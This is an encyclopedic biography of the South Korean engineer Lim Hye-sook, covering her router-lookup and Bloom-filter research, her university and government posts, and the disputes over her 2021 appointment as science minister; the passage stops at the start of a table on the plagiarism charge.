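# Lim Hye-sook: network engineer, Ewha professor and South Korea's science minister, 2021–2022

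## Her career in outline, and the institutions she worked in

Lim Hye-sook (born 1963) is a South Korean electrical engineer, a professor at Ewha Womans University in Seoul and a former Minister of Science and ICT. She studies how internet routers find the path for each packet of data, and the IEEE, an international engineering society, made her a fellow in 2025. In May 2021 she became the first woman to head the ministry, as Kim reported in *Im Hye-sook, Reviving Support for STEM Fields*, and she stayed until President Moon Jae-in's term ended a year later. Some sources write her surname as Im, and she signs her papers Hyesook Lim.

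After about eight years in industry and almost nineteen at Ewha, she took on three national posts within seventeen months: president of the country's main society of electronics engineers, chair of the council that oversees the state research institutes, and science minister.

### Posts and dates

Most of the dates below come from her Ewha Womans University profile, which omits her first job and the years of her Seoul degrees. Author biographies in two of her papers supply these details. *A Serial-Parallel Architecture for Two-Dimensional Discrete Cosine and Inverse Discrete Cosine Transforms* (Lim, Piuri and Swartzlander, 2000) gives the degree years, the job at Samsung Hewlett-Packard (a joint venture of the two companies) and a part-time fellowship at IBM. *On Reducing False Positives of a Bloom Filter in Trie-Based Algorithms* (Mun and Lim, 2015) gives the same degree years.

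| Dates | Post or degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Bachelor's degree, control and instrumentation engineering | Seoul National University |
| 1986–1989 | Development engineer | Samsung Hewlett-Packard, Seoul |
| 1991 | Master's degree, same department | Seoul National University |
| Jan 1992–Dec 1996 | Doctorate, electrical and computer engineering | University of Texas at Austin |
| 1995–1996 | Research fellow, part-time | IBM, Austin |
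| Nov 1996–July 2000 | Member of technical staff | Bell Labs, Lucent Technologies, New Jersey |
| July 2000–Feb 2002 | Hardware engineer | Cisco Systems, San Jose |
| Mar 2002–Feb 2006 | Assistant professor | Ewha Womans University |
| Feb 2005–Jan 2007 | Head, Department of Electronics Engineering | Ewha |
| Mar 2006–Feb 2011 | Associate professor | Ewha |
| Feb 2009–Jan 2011 | Associate dean, School of Engineering | Ewha |
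| Mar 2011–present | Professor | Ewha |
| Aug 2012–July 2014 | Associate vice president, faculty and academic affairs | Ewha |
| Feb 2018–Jan 2020 | Dean, College of Engineering | Ewha |
| 2020 | President | Institute of Electronics and Information Engineers (IEIE) |
| 21 Jan–25 Apr 2021 | Chair | National Research Council of Science and Technology (NST) |
| 14 May 2021–9 May 2022 | Minister | Ministry of Science and ICT |

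### Doctoral research: transforms on a grid of processors

In 1991 Lim won a Korean government scholarship to study abroad, and she started at Texas the following January. There she designed chips that compute Fourier transforms, work unrelated to the internet.

A discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each frequency a series of N measurements contains. The discrete cosine transform is similar but uses only cosines. Video standards such as MPEG-2 use the cosine version to compress pictures. It puts most of the visible content of a small block of pixels into a few of the resulting numbers, so the encoder can store the others coarsely. Transforming every block of every frame takes an enormous number of multiplications, so engineers wanted dedicated hardware for it.

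The transform of a square block of pixels X is Z = CXCᵀ, which takes two matrix multiplications. C is a matrix of cosines whose entry in row k and column n is cos((2n+1)kπ/2N), apart from a constant in the first row, and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. A chip can first compute Y = XCᵀ, which transforms every row, and then Z = CY, which transforms every column. Between the two steps, many earlier designs had to write Y into a separate memory and read it back in a different order, which took up extra chip area and time.

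Lim used a systolic array for this, which Chang and Yao define in *On Some Equivalent Configurations of Systolic Arrays* as a network of processors "that rhythmically process and pass data among themselves." Each processor is simple and exchanges data only with its neighbours. On each clock tick, it takes in one number from the left and one from above, does one multiplication and one addition, and passes numbers on.

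Engineers already had two ways to multiply matrices on such a grid. The first streams both matrices through, and each processor multiplies the pairs of numbers that meet in it and keeps a running total. The answer ends up inside the grid, and the chip needs extra time to shift it out. The second loads one matrix into the grid beforehand, one number per processor, and streams only the other through. The answer flows out at the edge, but the loading takes time. Engineers call both designs semisystolic because some of the data does not flow.

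Lim and Swartzlander (1994), in *Systolic array for 2-D DFT and 2-D DCT*, presented a transform array that needs no intermediate memory. As Lim and her co-authors explained in later papers, the array runs the two multiplication methods one after the other on the same grid of processors. The first multiplication leaves its result, Y, exactly where the second needs a preloaded matrix, so Y doesn't have to be moved between the two steps. Each processor spends N clock cycles on the first multiplication and N on the second, then starts on the next block. For a four-by-four block, sixteen processors switch roles every four cycles.

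Lim later extended the array to any number of dimensions in a book chapter she wrote alone, *Multidimensional Systolic Arrays for Computing Discrete Fourier Transforms and Discrete Cosine Transforms* (1997). She measured the design by chip area multiplied by the square of the computing time, a sensible choice because a designer can always gain speed by using more silicon. For a transform of k points in total, she estimated that the array comes within a factor of log k of the theoretical minimum.

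*Multidimensional systolic arrays for the implementation of discrete Fourier transforms* (Lim and Swartzlander, 1999) then used the array for long one-dimensional transforms as well. A transform can be rearranged as a grid if its length splits into factors with no common divisor. For example, a series of 15 points becomes a three-by-five table, which the two-dimensional hardware can process. Scopus lists a modest 31 citations for this paper and 20 for the 1994 one.

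The 2000 paper brought the design closer to an actual chip. Lim and colleagues sent numbers between processors one bit at a time to reduce wiring, but worked on many bits at once inside each processor to maintain speed. They estimated that the design would need about N²(151m − 69 + 90⌈log₂N⌉) logic gates for N-by-N blocks of m-bit numbers, or roughly 90,000 gates for eight-by-eight blocks of 8-bit numbers. These estimates came from a design on paper, and they did not report manufacturing a chip.

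Its reference list also confirms that her 1996 dissertation was titled *Multidimensional Systolic Arrays and Their Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform and Discrete Cosine Transform*. Earl Swartzlander is the obvious candidate for her supervisor, but none of these publications names one. He was a professor in her department, co-wrote her papers on the subject from 1994 and edited the book that included her chapter.

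### Bell Labs, Cisco and the move to Ewha

Lim joined Bell Labs in New Jersey on 11 November 1996, when it was the research arm of the equipment maker Lucent. Her work there is known only in outline. Her biography in the 2000 paper places her in a department for advanced video and distributed systems. It lists her interests as modelling error-correcting codes and designing chips for video processing and for SONET, a standard for sending data over optical fibre. Nokia, which now owns Bell Labs, includes *Multidimensional systolic arrays for the implementation of discrete Fourier transforms* among the laboratory's publications. But both that paper and the 2000 one continue her doctoral work, so they reveal little about her daily work at Bell Labs. The journal received the manuscript of the 2000 paper on 26 November 1996, fifteen days after she started.

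Patents do not clarify those years either. *Hyesook Lim*, an entry in Trea's patent database, lists four US patents with Ewha, one with Cisco and none with Lucent. But it covers an inventor living in Seoul, so it could miss patents filed from an American address.

The Cisco patent is more informative. It concerns access control lists, the ordered rules that network administrators set to control which packets a router lets through. Fast routers keep these rules in a special memory that compares a packet with every rule at once but returns only the first match, which is a problem when several lists apply to the same packet. Engineers usually merged the lists into one by writing out combinations of their rules, but two lists of a hundred rules each could produce up to ten thousand combinations.

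*Associative Memory with Entry Groups and Skip Operations* (Ngai, Joshi and colleagues, 2005), which names Lim as the fourth inventor, proposed keeping the lists of rules separate and adding a circuit behind the memory. The circuit checks the highest-priority match in each list. If that rule has a "skip" mark, the circuit ignores the whole list. It then uses the first match in the remaining lists. Each rule takes up only one place in the memory, so the memory can be smaller and cheaper.

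The American version, Cisco's *Merging indications of matching items of multiple groups*, was filed on 22 October 2003, twenty months after Lim had left the company, and lists her address as Seoul. The work presumably dates from her time in San Jose. The patent names her as one of four inventors without separating their contributions, but it shows that she was on a team working on packet classification, the sorting of packets by rules, which became one of her main research subjects in Korea.

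Lim changed fields completely, judging by her Ewha Womans University publication list. It has no journal article on transforms after December 2000, and its first on routers is from October 2003. Her fellowship at IBM, where she worked on the design of switch chips, may have given her some earlier experience of networking.

At Ewha, a women's university, she became head of her department while still an assistant professor. From 2017 to 2019 she led the university's group in WE-UP, a programme to train women as engineers, and chaired the council of the ten participating groups. Her profile lists her as a professor continuously since 2011, including her time in government, although a newspaper profile from April 2021 called her a former professor. She returned to research after leaving the ministry, and her publication list extends to a 2026 paper on synchronising data between vehicles.

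### The ministry, the research council and the engineers' society

The Ministry of Science and ICT pays for much of South Korea's public research and makes policy for telecommunications and digital technology. Its *2021년도 과학기술정보통신부 연구개발사업 종합시행계획* (2021), the research plan for the year Lim arrived, covers basic research, commercialisation and the training of researchers in both science and communications. During her term the ministry was also responsible for the space programme and the Digital New Deal, the Moon government's programme of public investment in data, networks and AI. A month after Lim took office, Gyung-Su Lee, a former deputy head of the international fusion project ITER, became vice-minister for science, technology and innovation, according to ITER.

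The National Research Council of Science and Technology (NST) sits one level below. It supports and oversees the state-funded research institutes, which numbered 25 in 2021. Its brochure for a joint recruitment fair, *2021년 과학기술분야 정부출연연구기관 온라인 공동채용설명회* (2021), lists institutes for aerospace, atomic energy, railways, traditional medicine and kimchi. Part of the council's job is to get the institutes to work together. In April 2021, when Lim was its chair, it was collecting ideas for joint projects from researchers at the 25 institutes and at four science and technology universities, according to UNIST's *Guidance on the request to submit the '2021 Creative Convergence Research Project'* (2021).

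The science minister helps choose the chair of the National Research Council of Science and Technology, the post Lim left to become minister. According to a 2024 notice from the council, a committee of its directors and the heads of the institutes recommends candidates, the minister proposes one of them, and the president appoints the chair for a renewable three-year term. If the same rule already applied in 2021, it was Lim's job as minister to propose the next chair, Kim Bok-chul, whose term began that July.

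Sources disagree about when she left the council. Ryu, in *Im Hye-sook, the 'Youngest Ever' and 'First Ever' Female Chairperson*, reported her appointment on 19 January 2021, and Lim's own profile dates the post from 21 January to 25 April. Other biographies extend it to 13 May, the day before she became minister. The earlier date is better, though only her profile gives it. It falls nine days after her nomination as minister on 16 April, when Kim, in *[Profile] Electrical and Computer Engineer Formerly at Samsung and Bell Labs*, described her as the current chair. The later date looks like a guess that she held one job until the next began. Either way, she served less than four months of a three-year term.

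She did not serve as minister and council chair at the same time. The University of Texas at Austin's *Hyesook Lim*, a page about an honour the university gave her in 2022, lists her as holding both posts, but Kim Bok-chul had chaired the council since July 2021.

The IEIE is a professional society with no power over public money. Its members are engineers who work on electronics, semiconductors, computing and communications, and one of its research journals published Mun and Lim's 2015 paper. English-language reports of her appointments often call it the Korean Institute of Electrical Engineers, which is a separate society. The University of Texas at Austin dates her leadership of the IEIE to 2019, but her profile gives her position as senior vice president that year and president in 2020. The profile is more likely to be right because it lists every office she held in the society, by year,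 from 2007 onwards.

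## Her research: how a router finds the right path quickly

Most of Lim's research since she joined Ewha concerns IP address lookup, in which a router uses a packet's destination address to find the table entry that gives its next stop. The router must do this for every packet, as fast as the packets come in. Of the 39 journal articles on her Ewha Womans University publication list, 37 deal with routers or with Bloom filters, a compact data structure that she used to speed up lookups. The other two come from her doctoral work on transforms.

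### Longest prefix match

Each entry in a routing table covers all the addresses that begin with the same bits, called a prefix. The entry 1101*, for example, covers every address that starts with 1101. Entries can overlap, since 1* covers all of those addresses too. When several entries match, the router uses the one with the longest prefix, because it is the most specific. This rule, called longest prefix match, makes the search harder than looking up a word in a dictionary, because the length of the matching prefix isn't known in advance.

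Mun and Lim illustrated the problem with a packet addressed to 110111 and a table of seven prefixes: 000*, 010*, 1*, 1101*, 110101*, 111* and 11111*. Real addresses are longer, with 32 bits in IPv4, the older internet addressing system, and 128 in IPv6.

The simplest method stores the prefixes in a trie, a tree in which each step down from the root adds one bit. For 110111, the first bit leads to the node for 1*. That prefix is in the table, so the router records it. The next two bits lead to 11 and 110, which are not in the table. The fourth leads to 1101*, a better match than 1*. The fifth bit is 1, but the only branch below 1101 is for a 0, so the search ends and the router uses 1101*.

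The router visited four nodes below the root, and an IPv4 lookup can take 32 such visits. Each visit is slow because a large table doesn't fit in the memory on the router's processing chip and is held in separate DRAM chips instead. On-chip memory is much faster than DRAM but also much smaller and more expensive, as Liu, Hu and colleagues explained in *Longest Prefix Matching with Pruning* (2019). Researchers therefore judge a lookup method largely by how often it has to read off-chip memory.

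The special memory in Lim's Cisco patent, which compares a packet with every entry at once, can also look up addresses without a search. But it is expensive and uses a lot of power, so in *On Adding Bloom Filters to Longest Prefix Matching Algorithms*, Lim, Lim and colleagues (2014) worked on methods that need only ordinary memory.

### Searching by level

In 1997 Marcel Waldvogel and colleagues proposed starting in the middle of the trie instead of at the root. The router keeps the nodes of each level in a separate hash table, a structure that finds an exact entry in about one step, so it can check whether a node exists at any level without walking down to it. If the node exists, the router tries a deeper level, where a longer prefix may match. If it doesn't, no node below it can exist, so the router tries a shallower level.

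In the example, the router first checks level 3 and finds 110. It then checks level 5, where 11011 doesn't exist, and finally level 4, where it finds 1101*. It needs three accesses instead of four. The difference grows with the length of the address. A binary search needs at most six accesses for 32 levels and eight for 128.

But 110 is not itself a prefix in the table. For the address 110001, the router would find 110, go deeper, find nothing, and have to go back and look for a shorter match. To prevent this, each such node stores the best match up to that point, here 1*, which has to be computed beforehand.

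Mun, Lim and Changhoon Yim removed that requirement in 2006 by using a leaf-pushed trie, which moves every prefix down to the ends of the branches. The prefix 1101* becomes two copies, at 11011 and 110100, which fill the gaps around 110101*. No prefix now lies above another, so the first one the router finds is the answer. For 110111, the router finds the node 110 at level 3 and a copy of 1101* at level 5, and stops after two accesses. The copies take up space, and in the largest table that Mun and Lim later tested, leaf-pushing raised the number of stored nodes from 452,732 to 576,370.

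### Adding a Bloom filter

Binary search still wastes memory accesses on nodes that don't exist, such as 11011 in the plain trie. A Bloom filter can rule out most of these nodes without accessing off-chip memory.

The filter is an array of m bits, all 0 at the start. To add an item, the router runs it through k hash functions, each of which gives a position in the array, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, it computes the same k positions. If any of those bits is 0, the item is certainly not in the set. If all of them are 1, the item is probably in the set, but it may be a false positive, meaning that it was never added and other items set those bits.

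The rate of false positives follows from how full the array is. Adding n items sets a bit kn times, and each time a given bit escapes with probability 1 − 1/m. It is therefore still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), or about e^(−kn/m). A false positive needs all k bits to be 1, so its probability is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

Using more hash functions makes the test stricter but also fills the array faster. The best compromise is k = (m/n) ln 2, which leaves about half the bits at 0. With 8 bits per item, k is about 5.5, and rounding up to 6 gives a false positive rate of about 2.2%. With 16 bits per item and 11 hash functions, the rate falls to about 0.05%.

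Liu and colleagues credit Sarang Dharmapurikar and colleagues with first using Bloom filters for address lookup, with a separate filter for each prefix length. Lim's group combined a filter with the binary search on levels. The method in Park and Lim's 2009 paper, *Binary Search on Levels Using Bloom Filter for IPv6 Address Lookup*, needed one to three memory accesses on average, with a table of only 1,096 prefixes.

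The router queries the filter before each access and reads off-chip memory only if the result is positive. In the example, a negative for 11011 reduces three accesses to two. In their 2014 paper, Lim and colleagues tested the idea on tables from the internet's backbone, with 15,000 to 220,000 prefixes, and found that the filter made the binary search 30–40% faster. They also added a filter to a method that searches several hash tables in parallel, where it replaced the complicated hardware for parallel access without slowing the search.

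### Checking the parent

A bigger filter makes fewer errors, but on-chip memory is scarce. The 2015 paper described a way to reduce false positives with the same memory. In a trie, a node can't exist unless its parent does. When the filter returns a positive for a node, the router therefore also queries it for the parent, or for the nearest stored ancestor if the table stores nothing at the parent's level. The filter's negatives are always correct, so if the second query returns a negative, the first positive must be false, and the router skips the table access.

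In the earlier example of the address 110001, the router has found 110 and queries the filter for 11000, which doesn't exist. If the filter returns a false positive, the router then queries it for 1100, which doesn't exist either, and will probably get a negative.

Mun and Lim simulated the method on five real routing tables with about 15,000 to 227,000 prefixes, using three times as many test addresses as prefixes. They tried the plain and the leaf-pushed trie, each with a smaller and a larger filter. Their results for the largest table, from the Australian telecommunications company Telstra, were as follows:

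| Trie | Filter size | False positive rate, without → with parent check | Average trie accesses, without → with parent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 128 KB | 0.111 → 0.085 | 3.514 → 3.389 |
| Plain | 256 KB | 0.026 → 0.018 | 3.108 → 3.070 |
| Leaf-pushed | 256 KB | 0.089 → 0.035 | 3.420 → 3.134 |
| Leaf-pushed | 512 KB | 0.014 → 0.005 | 3.066 → 3.016 |

In the leaf-pushed trie with the smaller filter, the parent check reduced false positives by 61% but required about 1.5 times as many filter queries. It reduced trie accesses by only 8%, because most accesses are to nodes that exist, and a filter can't eliminate those. Even with the larger filter and the parent check, searches took 3.016 accesses on average, so about three is probably the minimum for this kind of search on this table.

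Doubling the filter to 512 KB without any check worked even better, with a false positive rate of 0.014, so the parent check is most useful to a designer who has no memory to spare. The reduction of "up to 67%" in the paper's abstract is the best case among all the tables. The smallest was 16%, for a table called Grouptlcom in the plain trie.

Mun and Lim expected a lower false positive rate in theory. If the two filter queries are independent, the rate with the check should be the node's rate multiplied by its parent's. With 0.089 for both, that gives about 0.008, less than a quarter of the 0.035 they measured. They didn't explain the gap, but a likely reason is that a missing node can have a parent that exists. In the plain trie, 11011 is missing but its parent 1101 is there. The filter correctly returns a positive for the parent, so the false positive for 11011 passes the check.

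The other results fit this inference. In a leaf-pushed trie, every node has either two children or none, so a missing node has an existing parent only if that parent is a leaf. A plain trie also has many nodes with one child, and the check fails at the missing second child of each. With the same 256 KB filter, the check reduced false positives by 61% in the leaf-pushed trie but by only 31% in the plain one.

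### One access, and the trouble with updates

Mun and Lim developed the method further in *New Approach for Efficient IP Address Lookup Using a Bloom Filter* (2016), which has 60 citations in Scopus, about twice as many as Lim's most cited paper on transforms. Until then, the router had to check off-chip memory after every positive, because a false one could misdirect the search. They redesigned the search to prevent this. According to Liu and colleagues, the router queries the filter for longer and longer prefixes and doesn't need to confirm each result in the trie. In simulation, with a filter of reasonable size, the router found the right prefix with a single off-chip access, both on average and in the worst case.

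This is close to the best that any method can do while the table stays off the chip. But Liu and colleagues objected that the changes to the trie make updates "extremely difficult", and routing tables change all the time. In the seven-prefix example, if the route for 1101* changes, the router has to find and change both of its copies, and a short prefix in a real table can have many more. Deleting a prefix is even harder, because the router can't just set its bits in the filter back to 0 when other prefixes may share them.

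Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method designed for fast updates, and they tested it against Dharmapurikar's method, not Mun and Lim's. Their objection still holds because it follows from how leaf-pushing and Bloom filters work. Liu and colleagues also reported that the largest routing tables had nearly 700,000 entries in 2019, three times as many as the Telstra table.

Simulations like these compare methods fairly because every method gets the same table and addresses, but they are weaker evidence of how a router performs in service. In 2015 Mun and Lim assumed a perfect hash table, in which no two nodes are ever assigned the same place, and ignored the time that filter queries take. They counted memory accesses but did not measure packets per second, power use or the work needed for updates. Their results don't show that any manufacturer has adopted the method, and Liu and colleagues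 still considered the special parallel memory a good choice for fast commercial routers.

Lim's group later implemented some of its designs in hardware, using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Her publication list includes a 2019 lookup design with hardware architectures and a 2025 FPGA version of another search method, by Jinsol Lee and Lim. A working circuit is better evidence of speed than a count of memory accesses, though a prototype doesn't have to handle everything that a router on a live network does.

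### From addresses to rules, names and neural networks

Packet classification, the subject of Lim's Cisco patent, is a harder version of the same problem because the router has to match several parts of a packet, such as its source and destination addresses. She lists nine journal articles on packet classification from 2007 to 2017. Several use a quad-tree, which extends the trie to two addresses. Each step reads one bit of the source and one bit of the destination, so a node has four branches instead of two. Later articles added two techniques she also used for address lookup, Bloom filters and leaf-pushing, with leaf-pushing extended to two dimensions.

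From 2016 she also worked on named data networking, a proposed design for the internet in which a computer requests content by name instead of contacting a particular machine. Routers would need to find the longest prefix of each name that matches an entry in their tables. Names vary in length and can be much longer than addresses, so these tables take more memory. In *A new bloom filter architecture for FIB lookup in named data networking*, published in 2019, Hayoung Byun and Lim fitted the filters for up to 100,000 name prefixes into less than 3 MB, small enough for on-chip memory.

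Byun and Lim applied machine learning in *Learned FBF* (2022), which adds a neural network to a functional Bloom filter. This type of filter returns a value stored with an item instead of just a yes or no. A router could use one to get the next stop directly, but the filter sometimes fails to return the right value because different items share its cells. The neural network learns patterns in the stored data and classifies each input. Byun and Lim tested four small networks that read text character by character. The combination had 82.8% to 83.9% fewer search failures than an ordinary functional Bloom filter with the same amount of memory.

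That is a much larger gain than the parent check gave, but it has a similar limitation. *L-rCBF* (2023), a paper from Myongji University, describes learned filters of this kind as difficult to use with changing data. A network trained on one set of items won't necessarily be accurate for items that arrive later.

### Research since leaving office

Lim published a journal article on filters for named data networking in March 2022, while she was still minister. Since leaving office that May, she has worked mostly on set reconciliation, in which two computers with nearly identical collections of data each find out what the other has that it lacks. Sending the whole collection would waste capacity because most of it is the same.

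An invertible Bloom filter solves this by storing items so that the receiver can recover them. Each cell holds a count of its items, a combination of the items and a combination of short signatures computed from them. When a computer subtracts one filter from the other, the items that the two collections share cancel out. The computer then looks for a cell with a single item left, reads that item and removes it from the other cells that contain it. This usually leaves more cells with a single item, and the computer repeats the process until it has recovered all the differences.

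In *Set Reconciliation Using Ternary and Invertible Bloom Filters* (2023), Seungeun Lee, Byun and Lim reduced the work by first dividing the data into subsets. The two computers compare compact summaries of the subsets and put only the subsets whose summaries differ into the invertible filter. In simulations, the method outperformed existing ones that sent the same amount of data.

The next paper, *Decoding Errors in Difference-Invertible Bloom Filters* (2024), fixed a flaw in the recovery step. After the subtraction, a cell that holds several items can look as if it holds one. For example, two items from one computer and one from the other leave a count of 2 − 1 = 1. If the signatures also match, the receiver reads an item that never existed. Lim and her co-authors calculated how often this happens and developed a decoding method that detects it. In their experiments, a filter with twice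 as many cells as there were differences recovered the differences without errors, regardless of the size of the collections.

In *Edge-Cloud Visual SLAM*, Yoon and Lim applied this to robots that build a map from camera images while working out their own position. A small robot may need to send the distinctive points in each image to a server for processing, but consecutive images share many points. With an invertible filter, the amount of data sent depends on how many points have changed, so the method saves most when the view changes slowly. In tests on three public datasets, it reduced the data sent by 73.97%, 43.59% and 24.8%.

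A paper she wrote with A. Cho and J. Lee, accepted for 2026, uses invertible filters to synchronise data in vehicle networks and includes an FPGA accelerator. It continues her move from finding an entry in one table to keeping two sets of data the same.

### Awards

Her Ewha Womans University profile lists a research professorship from the LG Yonam Foundation in 2008 and the university's award for research in 2013. In 2014 she won the Woman Scientist/Engineer of the Year award from the ministry she later led, then called the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning. The government gave her a science and technology medal in 2020. In 2024, after returning to research, she received a paper award run by the Korean Institute of Communications and Information Sciences.

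Abroad, N2Women, a group for women who research networking and communications, named her one of its stars of 2019. Queen Mary University of London's *N2Women just announced their list for 2019 Stars in Networking and communications* lists her with Elisa Bertino of Purdue University and other established researchers.

IEEE elected her to its 2025 class of fellows "for leadership in the field of information and communication technology". Most citations in that class name a technical contribution. John Kim of KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, was elected for work on the design of high-performance interconnection networks. Lim's citation doesn't mention address lookup, Bloom filters or any other specific technology. IEEE seems to have been recognizing her career as a whole, including her public posts, more than her algorithms.

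## Leading engineering bodies, and the dispute over her appointment

Lim reached her first national post after long service in the IEIE, the electronics engineers' society. She joined its council in 2007. According to her Ewha Womans University profile, she then held various directorships until 2015, was vice president from 2016 to 2018 and senior vice president in 2019, and became the society's 50th president in 2020. She was the first woman to be president in the society's more than seventy years.

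The presidency seems to last a year. Korea University's *Professor Jong-Ok Kim Elected as President of the Institute of Electronics Engineers* (2025) describes the president for 2026 as the society's 56th, which fits a new president every year since Lim. Her year was the first of the pandemic, and little is on record about what she did as president. The society scheduled its autumn conference for 27 and 28 November 2020 at a convention centre in Gwangju, and the programme, *2020 추계학술대회* (2020), lists Samsung Electronics among the sponsors. Conferences are routine for an engineering society, so this one doesn't show what Lim wanted to change.

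The available information about her work for women in engineering is also mostly dates. In 2005 she was a director of an association of Korean women scientists and engineers. She led Ewha's group in WE-UP, the programme to train women engineers, for two years, and in the second year she was also dean of engineering and a vice president of the IEIE. Her profile gives no results for the programme, such as how many women it trained or where they went to work.

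The National Academy of Engineering of Korea, a body of senior engineers, admitted her as a general member in 2017 and a full member in 2019. She chaired its electrical and electronic engineering division in 2023–24, after her time in government, so the dispute over her appointment had not ended her standing among engineers.

### Three months at the research council

President Moon appointed her chair of the NST on 19 January 2021, and she took up the post two days later. She was the first woman to hold it and the youngest chair so far. Kim reported that the Federation of Korean Women Scientists and Engineers had recommended her.

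Moon's office, the Blue House, cited her research on high-speed networks and her presidency of the IEIE. Its spokesman hoped that her "fresh perspective" and communication skills would help science improve public safety and the quality of life. Ryu's report of the appointment does not include any plans from Lim herself.

She had little time to carry out any. Moon nominated her as minister 85 days after she started, and she left nine days later. The council's call for joint research projects went out in April, so she could not have seen any of them through as chair. Her successor did not take office until 26 July, according to Cha's *Kim Bok-cheol, Chairman of the National Research Council of Science and Technology*, so the 25 institutes, with about 20,000 staff, waited three months for a new chair.

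### From nomination to appointment

On 16 April 2021 Moon nominated a new prime minister and five ministers, including Lim. His Democratic Party had lost the mayoral elections in Seoul and Busan nine days earlier, and *Kim Boo-kyum, former four-term lawmaker, nominated as Korea's new prime minister* (The Korea Times, 2021) described the reshuffle as an apparent attempt to regain momentum. Judging by the posts listed in *Moon replaces prime minister, five Cabinet members* (Jung, 2021), most of the other nominees were politicians or senior officials. Lim had spent almost her whole career in companies and a university, so the opposition could examine her papers and conference trips but hardly any government record.

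A nominee for minister must answer questions from a National Assembly committee at a public confirmation hearing. The committee then votes on whether to adopt a report on the hearing. A nominee for prime minister must also win a vote of the whole Assembly. Han explains in *Yeo's Move to Force Appointment of 'Im, Park, Noh'?* that a minister needs no such vote, and that the president can make the appointment even if the Assembly never sends a report. A bad hearing can shame a nominee into withdrawing, but it can't block the appointment. Adopting a report doesn't clear the nominee of anything, because the committee's vote is political.

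Lim's hearing on 4 May went badly enough to put her appointment in doubt. Na reports in *Opposition* that the next day an official of the People Power Party, the main conservative opposition, ranked her case as the most serious of three that the party objected to. Some members of the governing party also had doubts. A union of public research workers published a poll in which 52.5% of its researchers opposed her.

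Three national science organisations rejected the plagiarism charge against Lim in a joint statement on 6 May, Cha reported in *Science and Technology Community Refutes Minister Nominee Im Hye-sook's 'Plagiarism' Controversy*. The women scientists' federation issued its own statement in her defence the next day.

Moon defended his choice at a press conference on 10 May. He said the country could get more scientists and engineers by bringing more women into the field, and that this required successful women as role models. He had also promised to give women 30% of ministerial posts. Yoon Hee-sook, an opposition lawmaker, objected that he should keep the promise by looking harder for women whose abilities others had overlooked. She argued that appointing an unqualified woman to meet a quota would set equality back (Heo, *Appointed Minister Despite Lack of Ability?*). In making this argument,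 she accepted the quota and the need for role models, so the disagreement was about whether Lim was fit for the job.

One of the three disputed nominees, Park Jun-young, withdrew before the vote. On 13 May the Democratic Party approved the prime minister in the full Assembly, with the People Power Party refusing to vote, and immediately convened the committees. Kang reported in *The Democratic Party unilaterally passes the Prime Minister approval bill* that the party adopted the report on Lim with no opposition members present. Jeon reported in *National Assembly Adopts Confirmation Report for Minister Im Hye-sook* that an opposition spokesman complained that the committee had refused to hear any procedural objections. Moon appointed Lim the next day.

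### Party membership and the NST post

Three of the charges against Lim concerned her professional conduct. No court, university or government body appears to have ruled on any of them since. Most of the detailed coverage comes from one newspaper, The Asia Business Daily, and much of it from one reporter, Kim Bong-su, who was fairly sympathetic to her. Before the hearing, Kim dismissed most of the opposition's claims as noise or factual errors in *Opposition Lacks a 'Knockout Blow,' Only 'Suspicions'*.

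The dispute over the NST post began with a recruitment notice of 9 November 2020, in which the council invited candidates for chair who were "not affiliated with any political party". According to Kim's *Nominee Im Hye-sook*, Lim belonged to the Democratic Party from 7 January 2019 to 11 January 2021. She was therefore a member throughout the search for candidates and left eight days before Moon appointed her.

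Park Dae-chul of the People Power Party argued that this made the appointment invalid, just as a university cancels an admission obtained by fraud. The NST replied that its bylaws bar the chair from belonging to a party but don't stop a party member from applying or accepting a recommendation. On this reading, the notice only meant that the successful applicant had to leave the party before starting. The Democratic Party's spokesman gave the same answer and said that even a child would understand it (Jeon, *Regarding Im Hye-sook Controversy, Ruling Party Says "People Power Must Stop Smearing Candidates"*).

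Lim told the hearing that she had asked the NST before applying and that it had seen no problem. She added that the notice itself might be at fault. The Democratic lawmaker Woo Sang-ho defended her by arguing that holding a party office would matter but ordinary membership should not. Under the bylaw as the NST described it, however, ordinary membership is enough to disqualify a chair.

The NST's reading fits the bylaw, which is meant to keep the chair neutral in office, but it fits the notice much less well. A party member who read the notice literally would not have applied, and would have lost a chance that Lim got by asking. The NST was also defending its own selection. The dates support her on the bylaw, because she had left the party by the time she took office, but she did not meet the literal terms of the notice when she became a candidate. If the NST told her what she said it did,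 most of the blame for that belongs to the NST.

### Family members at conferences

Opposition lawmakers also accused Lim of taking family members on publicly funded conference trips while she was a professor at Ewha. Park Sung-joong said that the destinations were all famous resorts and tourist spots and that her conference reports were poor. Lim apologised for having been thoughtless but said that she had paid her family's airfare and other costs herself. She said the trips were not holidays because she had attended meetings, presented papers and served as an officer at the conferences (Kim, *Im Hye-sook Hearing*).

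Under the rule at issue, public money should cover only the researcher's costs. Her answer on airfare doesn't settle who paid for the hotel. According to Kim, in *Are All Professors at Ewha Like That?*, Park Dae-chul said that if she booked one room with public money and her family slept in it, the family had a free ride. Park Sung-joong said the opposition had asked for documents showing that she paid her family's costs but had not received them.

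Democratic lawmakers answered that conference organisers abroad often invite families to attract researchers. Kim asked several professors about this in Kim, in *[Reading Science] Is "Attending Overseas Conferences with Family" a Custom?*. One, who had worked in the eastern United States for more than ten years, agreed that researchers often bring a spouse, especially to the final banquet, and said some organisers run tours for the guests. A professor in New York also said it was common and a personal choice, though he always travels alone because he treats a conference as work.

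The custom is real, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about the room. The first professor said that universities abroad also stop researchers from spending public funds on their families. If a hotel charges more for extra guests, he said, the researcher should pay the difference. Even when it charges nothing extra, he thought, the family is still getting a free stay. Many Korean institutions, including his own university, had tightened their rules in the previous few years and in practice banned such trips. The press reports don't include Ewha's rule at the time of Lim's trips, so it isn't clear whether she broke one.

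A professor in Korea worried that if even trips at the family's own expense counted against a nominee, no science or engineering professor could take high office again. That is a fair objection to the claim that bringing family is wrong in itself. Lim admitted that her family had come and that it was inconsiderate. It remains unknown whether public money covered any extra costs for them, and neither side is reported to have produced a hotel bill. The three science organisations that defended her papers did not comment on the trips.

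### Papers and students' theses

The plagiarism dispute concerned three papers from 2004 to 2007 that resembled master's theses by Lim's students. Her husband, Im Chang-hoon, an engineering professor at Konkuk University, was first author on two of the papers.

| Subject | Student's thesis | Journal paper | Authors |
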